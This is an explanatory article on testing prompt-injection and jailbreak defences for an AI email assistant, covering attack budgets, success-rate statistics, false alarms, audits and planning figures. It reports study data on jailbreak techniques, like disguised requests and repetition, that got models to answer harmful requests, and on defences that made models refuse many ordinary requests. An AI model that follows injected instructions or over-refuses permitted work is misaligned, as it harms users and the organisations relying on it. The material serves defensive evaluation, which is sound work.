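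RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B, and PISmith's stopped improving early in training. The researchers' own tool, which earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses an unfamiliar technique, reached about 0.60 and 0.77. This supports their explanation that narrow coverage is a cause, although they do not claim it is the only one and have not checked the ratings against human judgement.

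Testers can more simply sort attacks by how they mislead the system and report a result for each group. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, show how much the choice of technique matters. They tried to get GPT-4o to answer 100 harmful requests. Three well-known jailbreaks that give the model a fictional persona never worked in five attempts per request, so a tester who used only those would have reported a perfect score. Yet asking plainly worked for seven requests. A technique that disguises the request worked for 98 with 36 attempts each, compared with eight for plain requests repeated as often.

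### Step 4: set the threshold from real harmless traffic

The tester should set the filter's threshold using the organisation's ordinary mail, before looking at how the filter scores attacks. Otherwise, the reported detection rate may depend on a threshold that staff will abandon because it causes too many false alarms. Public collections of harmless text are a poor substitute for that mail, as Anthropic found when its jailbreak classifiers refused fewer queries on live traffic than on the public chats used to calibrate them.

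Suppose the email assistant's operator can tolerate one wrongly blocked message in 1,000. The tester runs the filter on 20,000 recent emails without blocking anything, reads the highest-scoring ones to remove any real attacks, and sets the threshold so that 20 harmless emails score above it. The tester then checks the threshold on the next 20,000 emails. Chance alone could produce about 9 to 34 false alarms, so 60 would suggest that the mail has changed or that the first sample was unusual.

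### Step 5: set an attack budget

The tester should decide how many attempts the attacker gets and report the attack success rate after several numbers of attempts. If the number of attempts isn't stated, readers may compare a rate per attempt with a rate per target. Luo and Han list three common definitions of the attack success rate. The first is the share of all attempts that succeed. The second counts a target as lost if any of several attempts works, and the third does so if any of several attack variants works. If 50 of 1,000 attempts succeed, spread over 20 of 100 targets, the rate is 5 percent by the first definition and 20 percent by the second.

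Luo and Han therefore give competing attacks the same number of queries, so an attack with more variants repeats each one fewer times. They also measure the effect of persistence alone by repeating plain harmful requests without any attack technique. The table shows how often these requests succeeded at least once, averaged over six models.

| Attempts allowed | Requests that succeeded at least once |
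|---|---|
| 5 | 22.7% |
| 15 | 30.0% |
| 36 | 34.3% |
| 80 | 36.8% |

An elaborate attack that succeeds 37 percent of the time in 80 attempts does no better than simple repetition. The curve of success rate against number of attempts also flattens, so a tester can plot it to see whether more attempts would have changed the result much.

A test should report both the share of attempts that succeed and the number of scenarios with at least one success. In Anthropic's coding tests on Claude Mythos 5, with probes added to inspect tool results for injected instructions, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45 to 0.41 percent, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Both changes are probably noise, but a vendor that could choose which measure to publish could report either an improvement or a decline.

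### What zero successes can show

Reported zeros need particular care. If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

A tester needs about 300 independent attacks with no successes to support a claim that fewer than 1 percent of attacks succeed. If one attack succeeds, the tester needs about 475. Measuring a detection rate near 85 percent to within 5 percentage points takes about 200 independent attacks, and measuring it to within 2 points takes about 1,200.

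Willison quotes a Trajectory Labs result of no successes in 720 attempts against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, ten on each of 72 scenarios. The upper bound on the success rate depends heavily on whether the attempts were independent. If all 720 were, the bound is 3/720, or about 0.4 percent. If the ten attempts in each scenario always had the same outcome, there were effectively only 72 trials, and the bound is about 4 percent.

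The truth probably lies between these extremes. If *r* is the correlation between attempts in the same scenario, the 720 attempts are equivalent to about 720 / (1 + 9*r*) independent ones. A correlation of 0.2 gives 257 independent attempts and a bound of 1.2 percent. Ten attempts can also miss a weak scenario. In the one computer-use scenario where attacks on Opus 5 worked, about 7.5 percent of attempts succeeded, so ten attempts would all fail 46 percent of the time.

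The Opus 5 system card's section on prompt injection reports a separate result of zero successful attacks, from Anthropic's own browser tests, and does not include the 72 scenarios. Professional attackers wrote the injections for the browser tests, which allowed ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. The table shows how many scenarios had at least one successful attack when the models used extended reasoning.

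| Model | No safeguards | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Opus 5 in auto mode had no failures in 129 scenarios, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at about 2.3 percent. But only 11 of those scenarios could reveal whether auto mode prevented a failure, because Opus 5 handled the rest safely without it. No failures in 11 scenarios is compatible with auto mode failing in up to 24 percent of the scenarios where Opus 5 needs it. The same calculation for Mythos 5 gives about 4 percent, because that model failed much more often without protection. Testers can therefore learn more about a safeguard by also trying it on a more vulnerable model, although its effect may differ between models.

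All these bounds assume that future attacks resemble a random draw from the same kind of scenarios. They don't cover a technique missing from the test, and rerunning the 72 scenarios any number of times would not reveal it. Anthropic also warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security.

### Step 6: measure lost usefulness and cost

A defence can block attacks by preventing the system from doing useful work. The tester should therefore record how many ordinary tasks the system completes when it is not under attack, how many of the user's tasks it completes during an attack, and how much extra time and money the defence requires.

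Llama-3.1-8B completed 40 percent of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks before He and colleagues trained it. Supervised training made it harder to attack than reinforcement learning did, but it then completed only 15 to 16 percent of those tasks, compared with 26 to 30 percent after reinforcement learning. The difference in task completion between defences can be even larger under attack. Help Net Security reports that PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than the researchers' final method in one test on Qwen3-4B. But because PromptGuard discards the whole document, the agent using it completed only 16 percent of the users' tasks, while the agent trained with the researchers' method completed 58 percent.

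*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured such side effects for 11 jailbreak defences on six open models. The table shows some of the results for Mistral-7B.

| Defence | Unsafe questions answered | Ordinary requests fully refused | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 2.0% | 55% |
| Self-Defend | 1.0% | 67.7% | 1% |
| Intention Analysis | 14.0% | 2.8% | 1% |
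| PriorityGoal | 10.6% | 0.0% | 48% |
| Llama Guard | 25.5% | 2.0% | 55% |
| Perplexity filter | 27.5% | 43.3% | 55% |
| SmoothLLM | 27.5% | 3.5% | 44% |

Self-Defend, which has the model examine a request before answering, let almost no unsafe questions through but made the model nearly useless. The perplexity filter, which looks for text that a language model finds improbable, did not affect maths accuracy. Zhang and colleagues recommend this kind of filter as a default for general assistants because it preserves accuracy and adds little overhead. But with the filter, all six models refused 43 to 45 percent of ordinary requests, compared with at most 3 percent without a defence, which is evidence against the recommendation. The filter may have flagged casually typed requests but not neatly written exam questions.

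The side effects also depended on the task. Llama Guard left Mistral's maths score unchanged but reduced its accuracy on health questions from 42 to 14 percent. A buyer should therefore test defences on tasks like its own. Delay and energy use varied too. SmoothLLM queries the model several times for each request, and it increased both by more than 400 percent on Llama-3.1-8B.

The study is a weaker guide to protection because its unsafe questions were plain requests rather than jailbreaks. SmoothLLM is designed to disrupt specially optimised attack text, so the test gave it little to disrupt.

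### What an industry test plan requires

Security companies already have some experience of independent testing. The testing company SecureIQLab wrote *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026), a plan for comparing commercial products that screen language models' inputs and outputs. It designed the plan to comply with a standard from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), but AMTSO is not responsible for the plan's content.

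The plan covers most of the second and sixth steps. Testers install each product with the vendor's recommended default settings in an environment that resembles a real company's, and disclose any changes. They confirm that the product works before attacking it, combine automated attacks with manual ones, and measure the delay it adds. Eight of the 32 scenarios contain only harmless material that looks dangerous, such as security training documents, malicious text quoted for analysis and 16-digit numbers that aren't payment card numbers. A random sample of mail might contain very little such material.

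The plan is less specific about persistence, since it calls for multiple iterations of each attack without giving a number and sets no attack budget. It also excludes products designed only to control AI agents, so it would provide little evidence about a safeguard like auto mode.

SecureIQLab's score is also hard to use as a planning figure because it combines blocking with logging. For each attack, a product gets 100 percent for blocking and logging it, 75 percent for blocking it without a useful log, 25 percent for only logging it, and nothing otherwise. If all attacks have equal weight, a product that blocks and logs 80 percent of them and only logs the rest scores 85 percent, the same as a product that blocks every attack but logs only 40 percent. Rewarding logging is reasonable because logs help staff investigate attacks, but a buyer needs the blocking rate separately.

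### A one-page report

A tester can fit the essential results on one page. The entries below are invented for the email assistant.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacker | An outsider who can send any number of emails and knows which filter the company uses |
| Harm | Private information leaves the mailbox |
| System | Exact versions of the model and filter; the assistant sends mail without asking the user |
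| Comparison | The same system without the filter |
| Source of attacks | Two collections the vendor did not use, including attacks newer than the filter |
| Variety | 20 techniques, 20 emails each |
| Threshold | Set on 20,000 real emails to block 1 in 1,000; blocked 26 of the next 20,000 |
| Prepared attacks that worked | Without filter, 120 of 400; with filter, 18 of 400 |
| Weakest technique | 8 of 20 emails worked with the filter |
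| Scenarios an adaptive attacker broke, without filter | 12 of 40 after 1 attempt, 26 after 10, 36 after 100 |
| Scenarios an adaptive attacker broke, with filter | 2 of 40 after 1 attempt, 7 after 10, 18 after 100 |
| Ordinary tasks completed | Without filter, 178 of 200; with filter, 174 of 200 |
| User's tasks completed during attacks | Without filter, 290 of 400; with filter, 344 of 400 |
| Added cost | 0.4 seconds per email and one hour of staff time a week |
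| Not tested | Images, calendar invites, languages other than English |
| Tester and date | The company's own staff, October 2026; repeat after any change to the model or filter |

The filter reduced successful prepared attacks from 120 to 18, so a vendor could summarise this page as "85 percent effective". Against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts, it only halved the number of broken scenarios. With 40 scenarios, the 95 percent interval for the share broken with the filter is wide, from about 31 to 60 percent.

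Of the 400 prepared attacks, 18 succeeded, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.9 to 7.0 percent for the success rate. That interval is probably too narrow, because eight of the 18 successes came from one technique. If attackers discover that technique and use only it, 40 percent of their emails might work.

### What a small team should do first

Few small companies could afford all of this. Two of the attack programs used by He and colleagues made up to about 250 attempts on each of 40 tasks, so testing one defence against one program could take roughly 10,000 runs of the agent. Someone also has to build the scenarios, check the results and repeat the test when the vendor updates the model. A rushed test might give a company false confidence, which could be worse than knowing it has no evidence.

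Naming the attacker and the harm is the first priority and the easiest step. It takes a meeting, and may lead the company to decide that the assistant doesn't need to send mail unsupervised. The next priority is to run a small, varied set of attacks on the whole system, with and without the defence. A team will learn more from 60 emails covering 20 techniques than from 1,000 copies of one email. Running the filter on the company's recent mail without blocking anything also takes little effort, because the mail already exists.

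A small test is much better at exposing a weak defence than at confirming a strong one. If 15 percent of attacks get past a filter, 20 independent attacks will reveal at least one miss 96 percent of the time. But if none of the 20 gets through, the true miss rate could plausibly still be as high as 14 percent. A team can reject a product that fails a small test, but a pass isn't enough reason to give the assistant more permissions.

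With another day, the team could ask someone to revise the failed attacks by hand and count the attempts. The vendor or an independent laboratory can run the large adaptive searches and the tests on attacks from held-out sources, and the team can ask for the results. Help Net Security suggests asking how many distinct techniques the vendor tested, how the agent performed against an attacker with hundreds of attempts, and how often the agent still finished its work. If the vendor can't answer, the company should treat the advertised percentage as untested for its purposes and restrict what the assistant can do.

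## How can test results and live data be turned into a planning figure?

A company that knows how well a defence stops several kinds of attack can estimate how often it will face each kind and take a weighted average of the results, instead of applying a flat discount. It then has to decide whether an average is the right measure for the harm it fears, and keep checking the figure after launch.

### Weighting each kind of attack

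Suppose tests show that the email assistant's filter detects 95 percent of attacks copied from public lists, 75 percent of reworded ones and 20 percent of adaptive ones. If *w* is each kind's share of all attacks and *d* is the detection rate for that kind, the overall detection rate is

*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + *w*₃*d*₃.

The table applies this to two companies that use the same filter.

| Kind of attack | Detection rate | Share at company A | Share at company B |
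|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 95% | 70% | 30% |
| Reworded | 75% | 25% | 40% |
| Adaptive | 20% | 5% | 30% |
| Overall detection rate | | 86% | 64.5% |

Company B should plan on a figure 25 percent lower than company A's, even though both use the same filter. If the vendor had tested the filter on company A's mix of attacks, company B would find it much less effective in production than in the test, entirely because its own mix is different.

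A benchmark from Uber shows how much a guardrail's overall catch rate can depend on the mix of requests. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) tested ways of getting a customer-facing agent to refuse both attacks and harmless requests outside its scope. A guardrail with a list of forbidden behaviour caught 87.2 percent of the attacks but only 14.5 percent of the out-of-scope requests. The test had about equal numbers of each, so the overall rate was 51 percent. It would have been 22 percent with nine out-of-scope requests for every attack, and 80 percent with nine attacks for every out-of-scope request.

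A guardrail with a list of permitted requests caught 97.0 percent of the attacks and 93.5 percent of the out-of-scope requests. Its overall rate would stay between 93.5 and 97.0 percent whatever the mix of the two. A buyer who can't predict which attacks it will face has good reason to prefer a defence that catches every kind at a similar rate, even if another defence has a higher average in the vendor's test.

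Estimating the shares is harder than measuring the rates, because a company's log contains only the attacks its filter caught. Suppose company A's log contains 665 copied attacks, 188 reworded ones and 10 adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks make up about 1 percent of that log, but the filter catches only a fifth of them, so about 50 were sent for the 10 it caught. Dividing each count by its detection rate gives roughly 700 copied, 250 reworded and 50 adaptive attacks, which match the shares in the table.

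This correction is least reliable for adaptive attacks, which matter most. A count of 10 is consistent with an expected count of about 5 to 18, which corresponds to between 24 and 92 adaptive attacks if the filter catches 20 percent of them. If it catches only 10 percent, the estimate doubles. A company should calculate its planning figure for several plausible mixes of attacks and see whether its decision changes.

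### When the average is the wrong figure

The average works well when losses are small and add up over the year, such as the staff time spent cleaning up after strange draft replies. If a single leak could ruin the company, the company needs to know the chance that no attack succeeds, which is hard to estimate from an 86 percent detection rate alone.

Of 1,000 attacks on company A each year, 50 are adaptive, and the filter misses 40 of them. Even if the filter caught 99 percent of adaptive attacks and the attempts were independent, at least one of the 50 would get through in about 40 percent of years.

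If the company could not recover from a harm, it should plan for the most capable attacker it realistically expects, making as many attempts as that attacker can. The planning figure for this filter is then close to zero, so the company assumes that the filter has failed and asks whether it could bear the result.

One objection is that worst-case planning can rule out any deployment, because one can always imagine a stronger attacker. Naming a realistic attacker before the test partly prevents this. The company can also use both figures for the same assistant, for example the average to budget for clean-up work and the worst case to decide whether the assistant should have access to payroll records.

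### Counting limits on access and actions

Expected loss accounts for limits on what the assistant can do. A company can estimate its loss for a year by multiplying four numbers: the number of attacks it receives that year, the share the filter misses, the share of missed attacks that succeed, and the average loss from each success.

The figures in the table are invented. They are based on 1,000 attacks a year, with a tenth of those the filter misses succeeding. Each successful attack costs $50,000 if the assistant can email anyone, and $500 if it can email only colleagues.

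| | 86% detection | 64.5% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the filter misses | 138 | 355 |
| Missed attacks that work | 14 | 36 |
| Loss if the assistant can email anyone | $690,000 | $1.8 million |
| Loss if it can email only colleagues | $6,900 | $18,000 |

Restricting the recipients cuts the expected loss by 99 percent under either mix of attacks, while planning for the wrong mix changes it by a factor of 2.6. A company with limited time should therefore probably decide what the assistant may do before trying to refine the detection rate.

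Unlike a deterministic block on outside addresses, a confirmation step should have its own measured rate in the calculation. Multiplying the miss rates of two safeguards is risky because they may fail on the same attacks. In Anthropic's study, the paid testers caught only 6 of the dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to its decisions.

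### Running a filter without enforcing it

A company can take its starting figure from test results and then correct it with live measurements. In *Lessons Learned in Building Agents for Cyber Defense*, a 2026 USENIX talk, Saxe argues for moving from laboratory evaluation to measurement in production. A validation set showed whether a change to a malware classifier had helped, but he argues that this method doesn't carry over to agents that may spend an hour investigating a company's network. Filters are closer to the old classifiers, but an email assistant that acts over many steps has some of the same problem as those agents.

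The safest live measurement is a shadow deployment, in which the filter scores real traffic but blocks nothing. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco uses one to update its commercial guardrails. Each new version runs beside the old one, which stays unchanged. Staff first compare the two on a curated set of prompts and correct systematic errors, then run the new version in shadow mode on production traffic. Finally, they move customers over gradually so they can reverse the change if something goes wrong.

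This procedure mainly protects against false alarms. A retrained model may suddenly block inputs that it used to allow, and a shadow run can reveal this before any customer's work stops. The procedure provides much weaker evidence about missed attacks. Cisco's staff review a sample of detections and near-misses, chosen by risk, novelty and possible impact. That sample would rarely include an attack that the filter confidently scored as harmless. Swanda and colleagues report no live detection rate.

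Comparing two versions of a guardrail also won't reveal an attack that both miss. Pal and colleagues warn that disagreements between a shadow policy and the active one are not error rates, because either policy could be right. Uber therefore has a stronger model label live examples without seeing the guardrail's decision. Where the model and the guardrail disagree, reviewers decide which is right. They also check a sample of the cases where the two agree.

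Uber reports that its guardrail wrongly blocks less than 1 percent of legitimate interactions in production and wrongly allows less than 2 percent of those it should block. On the benchmark, the best version's error rates were 3.6 and 4.7 percent, respectively. If the figures are comparable, the guardrail does better in production than on the benchmark, and discounting the benchmark result would have moved the estimate in the wrong direction. But Pal and colleagues do not give the number of live cases behind the production rates. Their evaluation also leaves out prompt injections hidden in documents, which are the main threat to the email assistant.

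A shadow run with no false alarms needs the same cautious interpretation as a test with no successful attacks. *BACGUARD* (2026) describes a guard against unauthorised access to web applications that blocked none of 1,732 harmless simulated requests, and puts the upper limit on the false-positive rate at 0.22 percent. At that limit, a company with 100,000 messages a day would wrongly block 220 of them daily.

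An absence of alerts can be even harder to interpret. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) ran a detector for made-up content in the output of his own AI system. He set the criteria for switching it from shadow mode to enforcement before looking at the shadow data, so that he couldn't adjust them to fit. In the 12 days after the switch, the detector raised no alerts. Wu doesn't count this as a success. He reports live precision as undefined, because precision is the share of alerts that are correct and there were none. This is one small system, and its detector does not look for attacks, but a company whose filter has raised no alerts for a month has the same problem.

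### Planting attacks and paying for findings

When a filter raises no alerts, a company can check whether it is missing attacks by planting some of its own. Staff send test injections through the same route as ordinary mail, with a harmless goal such as making the assistant write to an address the company controls. Because the staff know how many they sent, they can calculate the detection rate. Neither the filter nor the people who review its alerts should be able to recognise the planted messages as tests.

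Planted attacks also reveal faults that a laboratory test of the filter would not. While developing his detector, Wu found that its enforcement mode had silently done nothing. An accidentally disconnected email filter would similarly produce no alerts, but the first planted attack would reveal the disconnection.

But a company can plant only the attacks it has thought of. It can pay outsiders to look for others, as Anthropic did with its jailbreak classifiers. Their findings don't give a detection rate, because participants report what worked and may not record everything that failed. If only three people have spent an afternoon on a bounty, a lack of reports is also very weak evidence of safety.

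Bounty findings are more useful for adding a new kind of attack to the calculation. If someone gets past the filter by hiding instructions in a calendar invite, the company can plant 40 variations of that attack and measure what share the filter catches. It then has to estimate how common the attack will become.

### Auditing what the filter let through

Neither method measures how many real attacks the filter has missed. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) study how to find out what a screening step in general has missed, for example in a search for legal documents. They prove that reviewing the flagged items, however thoroughly, cannot show this, so an auditor has to read a random sample of the unflagged ones.

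Suppose the email filter has been running for several months. Staff have reviewed everything it flagged and confirmed 500 attacks. About a million messages went through unflagged. An auditor reads a random sample of 10,000 of them and finds one attack. That suggests 100 missed attacks in the million, so the detection rate would be 500 / (500 + 100), or 83 percent.

That estimate is very uncertain. If 554 of the million messages were attacks, a sample of 10,000 would contain no more than one of them about 2.5 percent of the time. If only three were attacks, the sample would contain at least one about 3 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval for missed attacks is therefore 3 to 554, and the detection rate could be anywhere from 47 to 99 percent.

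A company could make the same audit sound much more precise by quoting a margin of error. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), a critique of how vendors sell legal document searches, objects to claims such as a "margin of error of ±5%" because the margin comes from the sample size and doesn't apply to recall. By the usual formula, a sample of 10,000 has a margin of error of about 1 percentage point, but that margin applies to the share of unflagged messages that are attacks. Recall, the share of attacks that the filter caught, is far less certain because the estimate depends on a single attack found in the audit.

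A company that reports only its best estimate also has an incentive to check fewer messages. Webber (2012) points out in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that people who evaluate their own searches have an incentive to use small samples, which are less likely to contain something the search missed. If a filter has missed 100 attacks in a million messages, an audit of 1,000 of those messages will find none of the attacks 90 percent of the time, and the company could then report a detection rate of 100 percent.

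A larger sample helps, but the work increases quickly. If the auditor read 100,000 messages and found ten attacks, the estimate would still be 83 percent, with an interval from about 74 to 91 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the filter detects at least 95 percent of attacks, the auditor would have to read about 105,000 messages and find no attacks. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no audit can do much better in general, even if the auditor chooses each message based on the earlier ones. The number of messages to read grows in proportion to the unflagged traffic divided by the number of misses the company can tolerate.

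The calculation also depends on the auditor labelling every message correctly. If the auditor mistakes one harmless message in 1,000 for an attack, a sample of 10,000 will produce about ten false alarms along with the one real attack. The estimate of missed attacks then rises from 100 to 1,100, and the estimated detection rate falls from 83 to 31 percent. A second person should check every message the auditor labels an attack, which takes little time because there are so few.

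Auditors can save effort by sampling likely attacks at a higher rate than other messages. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, simulated this for a keyword filter that removes toxic comments. They used a second classifier to group the comments that the filter had let through, sampled the groups at different rates and weighted the results to correct for this. The best version needed about half as many human labels as a plain random sample to produce an equally precise estimate.

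About 4 percent of the comments their filter let through were toxic, whereas missed attacks may be one message in 10,000. Suppose a second model marks 20,000 of the million unflagged messages as slightly suspicious. The auditor reads 5,000 of those and finds 20 attacks, which implies about 80 in the group. The auditor also reads 5,000 of the other 980,000 and finds none, but that group could still contain almost 600. Sorting the messages gives a good estimate of the attacks among those the second model marks, but it does little to rule out a large number among the rest.

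Like a small test, an audit is better at showing that a filter is weak than at confirming that it is strong. It also requires someone to read other people's mail. Pal and colleagues limit the loss of privacy by sampling and redacting the content they keep, restricting access to it and deleting it after a fixed period.

### Updating the figure after launch

The company can update the rates and shares in its calculation as live results arrive. Suppose that three months after launch, company A plants 40 reworded attacks and the filter catches 24, or 60 percent. If the filter's true rate were still 75 percent, it would catch this few only about 3 percent of the time, so the company should probably plan on 60 percent until it has tested more. Investigations also suggest that attackers have begun to adapt.

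| Kind of attack | Share at launch | Detection at launch | Share after 3 months | Detection after 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 70% | 95% | 55% | 95% |
| Reworded | 25% | 75% | 30% | 60% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 20% | 15% | 20% |
| Overall | | 86% | | 73% |

The overall detection rate has fallen by 13 points. At the old detection rates, the new mix of attacks would have lowered it by 8.5 points. The other 4.5 come from the filter's weaker performance on reworded attacks. The company can ask the vendor to retrain the filter on reworded attacks, but even if that recovered the 4.5 points, most of the drop would remain, so the company may also need to restrict what the assistant can do.

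New kinds of attack need new rows in the table. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that the security company Sangfor put into production on 30 March 2026. By June, Sangfor had found 15 kinds of harmful input that the guardrail needed to learn. The researchers tested the guardrail on six of them using F1, a score out of 100 that falls if the guardrail misses harmful inputs or flags harmless ones. Its scores ranged from 22 to 84 at launch and from 96 to 99 after its updates.

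The low scores had different causes. At launch, the guardrail caught only 43 percent of requests for help with gambling. It caught 97 percent of jailbreaks that used role-play but also flagged 67 percent of harmless role-play. After the relevant updates, it caught at least 97 percent of both kinds and flagged less than 2 percent of the harmless inputs. A planning figure based on F1 would not have shown whether the guardrail was missing harmful requests or flagging harmless ones.

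The guardrail's scores on older public benchmarks barely changed over the same period, rising from 86 to 88 on one collection and from 94 to 95 on another. A buyer who monitored only those benchmarks would have missed both the gaps and the repairs. However, these are the vendor's own data, and Sangfor picked the six threats because they had got past the guardrail, so the results don't measure how far its protection fell overall. Three of the six were new categories of forbidden content rather than new methods of attack.

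Each update took 16 to 24 hours, down from 40 to 90 hours of manual work, but this excludes the time before someone notices the gap. Until the update is in place, the company should plan with the low rate for that kind of attack.

Different changes to the system affect different parts of the calculation. If the company replaces the assistant's model but keeps a separate filter, the filter's detection rates may still hold, but the share of missed attacks that work on the model will not. If the vendor retrains the filter or the company moves its threshold, the company needs to recheck every detection rate. Giving the assistant a new tool can raise the loss from each successful attack without changing the rates. The company should recalculate after each of these changes as well as on a regular schedule.

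### When a provisional discount is reasonable

Before launch, a buyer may have only the vendor's percentage. A discount can then serve as a temporary estimate, and the weighted average helps show what that discount assumes. Suppose the filter has the detection rates in the first table, and the ratio of copied to reworded attacks is the same as at company A. The overall rate falls to 70 percent when 28 percent of attacks are adaptive, and to 60 percent when 43 percent are. A company that cuts 85 percent to between 60 and 70 percent is therefore assuming that roughly 28 to 43 percent of attacks will be adaptive, and it can ask whether that is plausible.

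A discount is easier to defend if it accounts for one specific gap, such as the share of attacks expected to arrive as images that a text filter can't read. Once the company has reviewed a few months of real attacks, it can replace that share with a better estimate.

A provisional figure is reasonable when a missed attack would do limited, reversible damage and the company has set a date for replacing the figure. The company could limit the damage by letting the email assistant draft replies but not send them for the first month. Meanwhile, staff could run the filter in shadow mode and plant 40 attacks of each kind. If the filter flagged only 10 of the 40 reworded attacks, the company would know well before the month ended that its 60 percent planning figure was too high for those attacks.
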